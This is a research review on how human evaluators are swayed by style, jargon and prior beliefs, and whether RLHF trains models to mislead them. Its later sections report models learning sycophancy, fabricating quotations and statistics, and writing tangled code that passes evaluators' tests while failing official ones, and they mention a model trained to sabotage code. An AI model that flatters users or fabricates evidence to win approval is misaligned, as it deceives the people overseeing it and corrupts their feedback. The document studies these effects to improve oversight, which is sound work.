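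The quality of the explanation is one reason for the disagreement, and the reader's task may be another. Huang and Wang (2024) tested corrections of climate misinformation with and without jargon. When participants were told to focus on accuracy, jargon made the corrections more effective, partly because people processed them more systematically and found them more credible. Without that instruction, jargon made them less effective. Evaluators of AI outputs are often told to focus on accuracy too. However, the experiment tested jargon in corrections of false claims, so it doesn't show that jargon would help a false claim as much.

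The effect of jargon on empty explanations is also fairly easy to reduce. Cruz and Lombrozo asked participants to write their own explanation after rating someone else's. Satisfaction with circular explanations that contained jargon then fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with plain circular ones rose by 0.13. Asking a follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer also helped. Either step would be simple to add to a labelling task but would make each label slower and more expensive.

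### What the evaluator already believes

On contested topics, an evaluator's own opinion can matter more than anything in the text. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate an argument about each. Good arguments offered strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

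In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, Hedrih (2025) reports that participants rated good arguments higher, but that whether an argument agreed with their beliefs had roughly three times as much effect as its quality. The result was much the same when participants stated their opinions after rating the arguments instead of before.

The exact ratio shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it compares the whole range of belief, from "extremely false" to "extremely true", with the gap between one set of good arguments and one set of bad ones. If the bad arguments had been worse, quality would have looked more important.

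*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, which kept every argument to 75 words and used two types of bad argument. Some contradicted themselves, with a point against the conclusion between two points in favour. Others relied on a politician, celebrity or organisation that endorsed the conclusion. The 152 participants rated the good arguments highest, the self-contradictory ones second and the appeals to authority lowest. In a similar experiment that Hedrih describes, the left-wing and right-wing versions of the self-contradictory arguments contained nearly the same sentences in a different order, and people preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

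In preference labelling on political or moral questions, evaluators' prior beliefs give an advantage to answers that agree with them, which could reward sycophancy. Prior belief matters much less in debates about a story the judge has never read, because the judge starts with no opinion to defend. That leaves less to offset the influence of a persuasive style.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on checking. An evaluator has to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. With probability $v$ the evaluator verifies the content and then chooses correctly. Otherwise the evaluator goes by presentation, and picks the more persuasive answer with probability $s$. If the wrong answer is the more persuasive, accuracy is

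$$A = v + (1 - v)(1 - s)$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.7. An evaluator who verifies 30% of the time has an accuracy of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, hardly better than a coin toss. One who verifies 80% of the time has an accuracy of 0.86. The first evaluator is less accurate only because they check less often, since both are equally easy to sway when they don't check.

Correct answers can be persuasive too. Let $c$ be the probability that the correct answer is the more persuasive of the two. Accuracy then becomes

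$$A = v + (1 - v)\,[\,cs + (1 - c)(1 - s)\,]$$

With $s$ still at 0.7, the results are:

| How often the correct answer is the more persuasive ($c$) | Accuracy at $v = 0.3$ | Accuracy at $v = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

When $c$ is 0.5, $s$ has no effect on average accuracy, because persuasion helps the evaluator as often as it misleads. An evaluator who follows persuasiveness more closely does better on average when $c$ is above 0.5 and worse when it is below. People who hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute are partly hoping that debate keeps $c$ well above 0.5.

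If an equally articulate opponent completely cancels the advantage of style, an evaluator who doesn't verify can only guess. Then $s$ is 0.5 and accuracy is $(1 + v)/2$, whatever the value of $c$. An evaluator who verifies 30% of the time would have an accuracy of 0.65. This is better than the 0.51 the same evaluator reached when style was misleading, but worse than the 0.73 reached when the correct answer was usually the more persuasive. An opponent who points to the flawed step helps more, because this raises $v$.

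The model is too simple in at least two ways. It treats $v$ as independent of style, but a smooth text may discourage checking. Fick and colleagues cite earlier work on an "easiness effect", in which readers of jargon-free science overestimate how well they understand the subject. The model also assumes that checking always gives the right result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns research tasks where people's judgement of correctness is systematically flawed. Scientists have usually corrected such errors by testing and revising ideas over many years. But if people wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

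### The case for experiments on people

The real values of $v$, $s$ and $c$ depend on people and the texts they read. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that researchers would have to run experiments to find out whether people judge well enough, and that most AI safety researchers lacked the training to run them. Their main example was debate.

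Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Judges will do better with debaters than alone if they can follow arguments they could not have devised and set aside a bias once someone points it out. They may do worse if they welcome anything that confirms a bias, because the debaters will learn to supply it. Debate may therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and they allow that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

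AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed using human debaters instead. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Experimenters need to give the debaters more knowledge than the judge, find a false answer that sounds plausible, and remove "tells", the signs of lying that people show and an AI might not.

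Signs that give away a liar are hard to avoid. In one trial game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since a human liar struggles to invent them that quickly. Winning that way does not show whether an honest player would beat a debater that can invent details instantly.

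In an informal debate between experts on whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding and so did not correct it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Irving and Askell do not treat these trials as data, but they conclude that the format of a debate matters a great deal.

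They worried mainly that experiments would make a method appear to work when it does not. Most experts have little practice at lying, so the honest side may win because its opponent lies badly. But they also pointed out that engineers have more freedom than scientists who study ordinary life. Engineers can select good judges, train them, and stop asking questions that people answer badly. Research on forecasting also gave some hope. For years, certain amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training still improved forecasters' accuracy a year or two later.

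Researchers can now study debate with language models instead of human stand-ins. When Liu and colleagues did so in 2026, rhetorical devices moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. Questions about the judges remain open, and cognitive scientists have begun to organise to study them. In a 2026 workshop proposal that cites Irving and Askell, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures. They point out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, that an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it, and that people often stop searching once they find something good enough. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to judgements of open-ended text.

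*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris and colleagues, including Irving, proposes a research programme around five bottlenecks in human supervision. Two, limited attention and limited expertise, restrict how much an evaluator can verify. A third, biased and context-sensitive judgement, affects what happens when the evaluator doesn't verify. The other two are disagreement over values and people's limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.

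*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that human evaluators are fast becoming the weak point in oversight as AI outputs grow longer and more complex. One response it considers is to give evaluators AI assistance, which could let them verify more. But the assistant's advice is also AI text, so evaluators have to decide how far to trust it.

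## Do preference labels reward style over correctness?

In 2023, researchers reported that evaluators missed errors in assertive answers and sometimes preferred convincing false answers to true ones. These findings led many people to conclude that preference labels reward style, which is a broader claim than later experiments support. People dislike some of the styles they were supposed to favour, such as jargon and padding, and reward models trained on human labels can be more biased than people are.

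### Assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain, or to use either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each output. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

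| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which crowdworkers saw a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive outputs, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in cautious ones. The researchers had instructed the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language had no comparable effect.

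The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs. They also knew the hypothesis and could see which outputs sounded confident. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is harder to explain by chance, because it grows from about 5 points for cautious outputs to 22 for assertive ones.

But the instructions to be assertive or cautious changed more than tone. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin, its assertive answer gave a recipe. Its cautious answer included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that evaluators overlook more errors in assertive answers, but not that tone alone is the cause.

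A separate group rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with how assertive the output seemed (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could run either way, since good answers may simply sound more assured. In another part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Evaluators may not mind factual errors, or they may not notice them.

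Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected how they checked it for errors. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question, which was irrelevant but no less factual than usual. The crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well. Asking evaluators to score accuracy separately therefore doesn't fully prevent their impression of an answer's quality from affecting the accuracy score.

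### Sycophantic answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in existing labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a version of the formula behind reward models:

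$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, while $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight in the labels. No single feature shifted an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, enough to raise it from 50% to 56%. Two features with that effect would raise it to about 62%.

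Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer evaluators preferred. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, so the labels rewarded both. The analysis is observational and relies on GPT-4's reading of each answer, so it cannot show that agreement with the user caused the evaluators' choices.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions, such as that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph defending the misconception and another refuting it. The defence had an advantage because the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two paragraphs without looking anything up.

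The crowdworkers usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true. They were not the users who held the misconception, so the false paragraph did not flatter them. The experiment therefore tests whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood when they cannot check it.

Some of the decline may come from the items themselves. The hardest group includes the claim "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", which is partly a matter of interpretation, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the claims they labelled misconceptions may be true.

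The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels, preferred a false paragraph 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right". A one-line denial is a poor answer even when it is correct, so this result is weak evidence about how the reward model weighs truth. The model usually chose correctly when the alternative was a full refutation, but it still picked the falsehood 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

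An answer may be right to agree with the user, so a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used an AI judge to score both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

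Besides HH-RLHF, they did this for data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and for Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries choose among four answers.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
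| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter. Rewarding agreement with a valid claim is not a labelling error. In Chatbot Arena, however, people favoured agreement most when the user was wrong.

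The reason may be that Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined they had written the request. This would fit Deans-Browne and Singmann's finding that people rate an argument more highly when they already share its conclusion. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their evaluators and the models that wrote the answers. When more was at stake for the user, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, so a single human taste for flattery would not explain all three datasets.

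Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their AI judge against people, and it matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples. But they could not control how the answers differed, so a more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Experimenters can deal with this problem by writing the pairs themselves. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did so for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For jargon, the procedure was:

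1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer with more technical terms.
3. It rewrites that version in plain language.
4. Evaluators compare the versions from steps 2 and 3.

A rewrite can introduce accidental changes, such as corrections to clumsy sentences. If evaluators compared the jargon version with the original answer, they might be responding to those changes rather than the jargon. With the second rewrite, both versions have been through the same process.

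Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers used the majority judgment. For the first four features, the evaluators were paid participants who had passed a test for AI work and had to explain each choice. Judging the vagueness pairs often required knowledge of language research, so the researchers did it themselves.

When human evaluators had a clear majority preference, it favoured the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in only 20.9%. The study's four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the jargon version 47.5%. They also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness, often by choosing a broad overview over a specific answer.

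Reward models were more biased than people on only some features. They chose the more structured version, typically a list, 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Large commercial models acting as AI judges chose the agreeable version much more often, about 75% to 85% of the time.

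The majority figures overstate how much people agreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, so evaluators were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Many individual evaluators preferred the longer version but were usually outvoted.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hosking and colleagues, whose evaluators rated longer outputs higher until the text became repetitive. The likely explanation is that longer answers usually contain more information. When a model isn't told how much to write, a 300-word answer may contain more information than a 100-word one, but a model told to lengthen a finished answer mostly adds padding. Even then, length is not fully separated from content. In one sample pair about exercise, the longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes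 a day and a point about the stress hormone cortisol.

Ordinary preference labels can be misleading about whether people like jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. Jargon in ordinary answers probably accompanies things that people value, such as detail or expertise. The researchers also suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs, which could make people react against it more strongly than they normally would.

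This may also be how reward models become more biased than people. If jargon often appears in chosen answers, a reward model can learn to give higher scores for jargon itself. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. The researchers reduced this bias by training on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. A reward model trained this way on length, jargon and vagueness together chose the answer with more jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human figure.

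### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, cannot rewrite the answers that its visitors see, so its operators correct for style statistically. The usual ranking applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with a strength $\beta$ for each model instead of a score for each answer. If voters like long answers, a model that writes at length gets a higher $\beta$. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

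$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots)$$

Here $z_1$ might measure how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $z_2$ how many more headings or lists it has. The regression estimates the weights $\gamma$ and the strengths $\beta$ together. The adjusted $\beta$ estimates how well each model would do if the two answers had the same style.

In an invented example, models X and Y meet 1,000 times, and X usually writes the longer answer.

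| | Comparisons | Won by X | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| X's answer is shorter | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| All | 1,000 | 542 | 54.2% |

The ordinary formula gives $\beta_X - \beta_Y = 0.17$, because $\sigma(0.17)$ is about 0.542, so X ranks above Y. For style control, let $z$ be $+1$ when X's answer is longer and $-1$ when it is shorter. The two rows then give two equations:

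$$\beta_X - \beta_Y + \gamma = 0.41, \qquad \beta_X - \beta_Y - \gamma = -0.80$$

The numbers on the right are the values at which $\sigma$ equals 0.60 and 0.31. Solving the equations gives $\gamma \approx 0.60$ and $\beta_X - \beta_Y \approx -0.20$. If their answers were equally long, X would beat Y about 45% of the time, so Y now ranks first. The method needs the 200 comparisons in which X wrote less, because if X's answers were always longer, no calculation could separate the effect of X's quality from the effect of its length.

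LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text), and the ranking changed. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than many users expected. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Other rankings use the same idea, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

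A changed ranking shows that votes correlate with style, but not that style caused them. In the invented example, X's longer answers might win because they include a step that Y leaves out. Voters who looked only for that step could produce the same table, and the correction would then penalise X for being more helpful. Arena acknowledges a similar limit in its analysis of emotional tone, since answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better.

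Correcting votes for style can remove too much or too little. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading individual comparisons, GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short and have no lists, so a regression on length and formatting could attribute to style some of the votes that Claude lost by not answering. Any style that the regression leaves out, such as a confident tone, still counts towards a model's strength.

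The French government runs a similar site, mostly in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site has collected more than 250,000 votes since October 2024. They warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or have more emojis, even when the information is no better. Some voters may not read both answers, and a faster model may seem more reliable.

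These are caveats, and Termignon and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of the effects. The site collects no information on voters' age, education or profession, so researchers cannot test whether style matters more to some groups. Users also know that their prompts may be published and tend to keep confidential work off the site, so its votes are weak evidence about law, medicine and other fields where a well-written error could do the most damage.

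### Expert and lay evaluators

Experts should be harder to sway because they can check more of the content. The largest test of expert preferences, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), covers 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians chose between anonymous answers from 13 models and also rated answers from −2 to +2 for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. A negative rating meant a clinically significant problem.

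The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, received a negative rating for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers warn that these rates are not directly comparable because the models did not receive the same cases. For example, models that can process images were given difficult heart traces more often.

A more informative analysis covers 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician rated both answers. The preferred answer was rated less accurate than the other in 2.1% of them, and no more accurate in 39.0%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude from figures like these that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

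The same figures can be read more favourably. If the preferred answer was rated less accurate in 2.1% of cases and no more accurate in 39.0%, the two answers were rated equally accurate in about 37% and the preferred one more accurate in 61%. When clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time, and the corresponding figure for harmlessness is about 93%. Choosing the clearer of two equally accurate answers is reasonable, although a reward model trained on that choice would have no information that their accuracy was equal.

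The clinicians' accuracy ratings may also have followed their preferences, as the crowdworkers' error reports did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. No outside expert established which answers were correct. If an answer's fluency kept a clinician from noticing an error, that clinician would have preferred the answer and rated it accurate, and the data would show no conflict between preference and accuracy.

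Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well two sets of features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than chance. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, what the researchers call surface features scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. The first two figures add up to far more than the third, so the two sets must largely predict the same choices.

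The surface features are length, rated clarity and rated completeness. Completeness can be a matter of safety, since an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction is incomplete. The slightly better fit is therefore not evidence that clinicians put style before safety.

Length alone is more worrying. Winning answers tended to be longer, yet about half of the accuracy ratings for long answers were negative, compared with 24% for short ones. The models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate when answers were short (a correlation of 0.62), but not when they were long (0.01). This pattern is consistent with long answers being harder for clinicians to check, although difficult cases may produce both longer answers and more errors, and a correlation across about a dozen models is imprecise.

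No lay evaluators judged the same medical answers, so the study cannot show how much the clinicians' training helped. Hosking and colleagues did compare their own checks with crowdworkers' on the same kind of output. When the models had no instruction about style, the researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. But the researchers were taking particular care and were not specialists in the subjects of the texts, so the difference may have more to do with effort than expertise. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had both crowdworkers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws, and they report a worrying bias in how answers with factual errors were rated.

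### Separating style from correctness

None of the deliberation studies varied style while holding content fixed on questions with known correct answers. Each study of human preferences meets only some of these conditions.

| Study | Style changed on purpose? | Content kept the same? | How correctness was established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Yes | No | Researchers' own checks |
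| Sharma and colleagues, existing labels | No | No | GPT-4's comparison |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Only by polishing the false side | No | Known, with some doubtful items |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Not measured |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | No | No | AI judge's view of the user's claim |
| LMSYS | No, adjusted statistically | No | Not measured |
| Elhassan and colleagues | No | No | The same clinicians' ratings |

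Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to isolating style, but they never compare a correct answer with a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues do, using responses about misconceptions, but they polished only the false paragraphs. Without equally polished refutations, nobody can tell how many of the crowdworkers' mistakes were due to the polish and how many to not knowing the answer.

A method from research on AI judges would help here. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, from biases, which come from irrelevant features. They start with pairs that an AI judge gets right, so that errors aren't counted as bias, then add a feature such as a confident tone and count how often the verdict changes.

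The same procedure would work with people if different evaluators saw the plain and altered versions. Researchers would also need to add the style to the correct answer in some pairs and to the wrong one in others, as Liu and colleagues did for debates. The results could differ from those for pairs in which both answers are sound. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made explanations more satisfying only when the explanations were circular, so needless jargon might still mislead evaluators in an empty answer even if they reject it in a good one.

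## Does training on human approval produce models that mislead evaluators?

Bias in preference labels does limited damage when evaluators only rank finished answers. But RLHF keeps updating the model towards answers that score higher, so the model may learn to give wrong answers that are harder to catch than any the evaluators labelled.

Wen and colleagues write $R^*$ for true correctness, $R^{\text{human}}$ for the verdict of an evaluator with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ for the automatic score that training maximises. They hypothesise that if $R^{\text{train}}$ has the same weaknesses as the evaluators, training can raise $R^{\text{human}}$ while $R^*$ stays the same.

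Models have often gamed the training reward without fooling human evaluators. For example, one early summarisation model scored well on an automatic measure with summaries that people could barely read. Fooling evaluators is harder because the model never receives their verdicts during training, so any trick it learns for raising the automatic score must also work on people.

### How training magnifies a small bias

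Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in the labels grows during training. They start from the ideal result of RLHF:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its score, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens this effect.

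Suppose that evaluators choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer then scores 0.2 points higher. If 30% of the model's answers agreed with the user before training, 54% will agree after training at $\beta = 5$ and 76% at $\beta = 10$. Training amplifies a preference for the truth in the same way. If evaluators choose the agreeing answer only 45% of the time, the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 14% at $\beta = 5$.

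Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A model that had been through full RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

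These experiments used reward models in place of people. They show that optimisation can make a model endorse more errors, but not that an evaluator would believe those errors.

### The experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues did test people, on two tasks with known answers. The first task used questions from QuALITY, the dataset Michael and colleagues used for debates. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers. A small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose an answer and argued for it. For the second task, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

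The researchers ran RLHF on the QuALITY model with either a task-specific reward model, trained on earlier human verdicts about QuALITY arguments, or a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a cruder imitation of evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

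Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the QuALITY answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per judgement, far too little to read it all. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

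| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

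Approval rose much more than correctness, and evaluators made more mistakes in all three cases. On QuALITY, evaluators were wrong 43% of the time even before RLHF. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so they were learning very little in three minutes. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they did worse than guessing.

Greater leniency cannot explain that result. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and error rate imply that evaluators accepted wrong answers about 22 percentage points more often and correct answers about 10 points less often. For the general reward model, the same calculation gives increases of 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for correct ones.

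Carelessness is not a good explanation for the errors either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. But with only ten evaluators, the programming result was barely significant ($p = 0.049$).

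In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead. The models gave more correct outputs, and the false positive rate rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. On QuALITY, though, the new reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it. Evaluators found the resulting arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure. So the comparison doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded arguments accurately.

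### What had misled the evaluators

When evaluators explained their verdicts on QuALITY, they often cited evidence that the model had made up. One question was what would happen if research funding moved towards open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with a loose, general argument. After RLHF, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of figures about economic growth, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

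The model had made up evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was irrelevant or supported the other answer. Its early arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments stuck to one side, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot. Some quoted real sentences from the passage out of context, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

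Programs misled people in a different way. After RLHF, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The program from after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's. Programs written after RLHF also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

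Persuasive presentation explains only part of this effect. An evaluator who trusts an invented statistic is making a reasonable inference from false evidence. The tangled programs were no more eloquent than the earlier ones, but they were harder to check, which makes evaluators less likely to verify the output at all.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on programs written after RLHF. One possible reason is that deliberate sabotage shows up in a model's internal activity, whereas an ordinary model may have no internal sign that its program is wrong.

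### What the models could see during training

The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and a critique followed at the same conference a year later. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute Wen and colleagues' claim to have observed this under standard RLHF. They had planned to build on the original paper's code, and when they ran it they found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

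They traced this to the reward models scoring the QuALITY arguments without seeing the story. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could not tell whether a quotation was real. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

The model being trained also saw too little of the story. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and in about 88% of cases they did not. In those cases, the model could do little more than guess an answer and make its argument sound good.

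They then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They switched to a newer version of Llama that could take in longer texts, so that both the model being trained and the reward model received the full story. They also required the model to reason before answering and gave the reward model clearer instructions. Accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%, along with the reward model's score. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

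Because the repair changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and instructions with the story cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose, did not return. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and the researchers lacked the computing budget to find out which.

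People could still be misled even without that pattern. If a model's arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed at chance, the false positive rate would still rise. Only a test with human evaluators could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not test the task-specific reward model, even though it lacked the same information.

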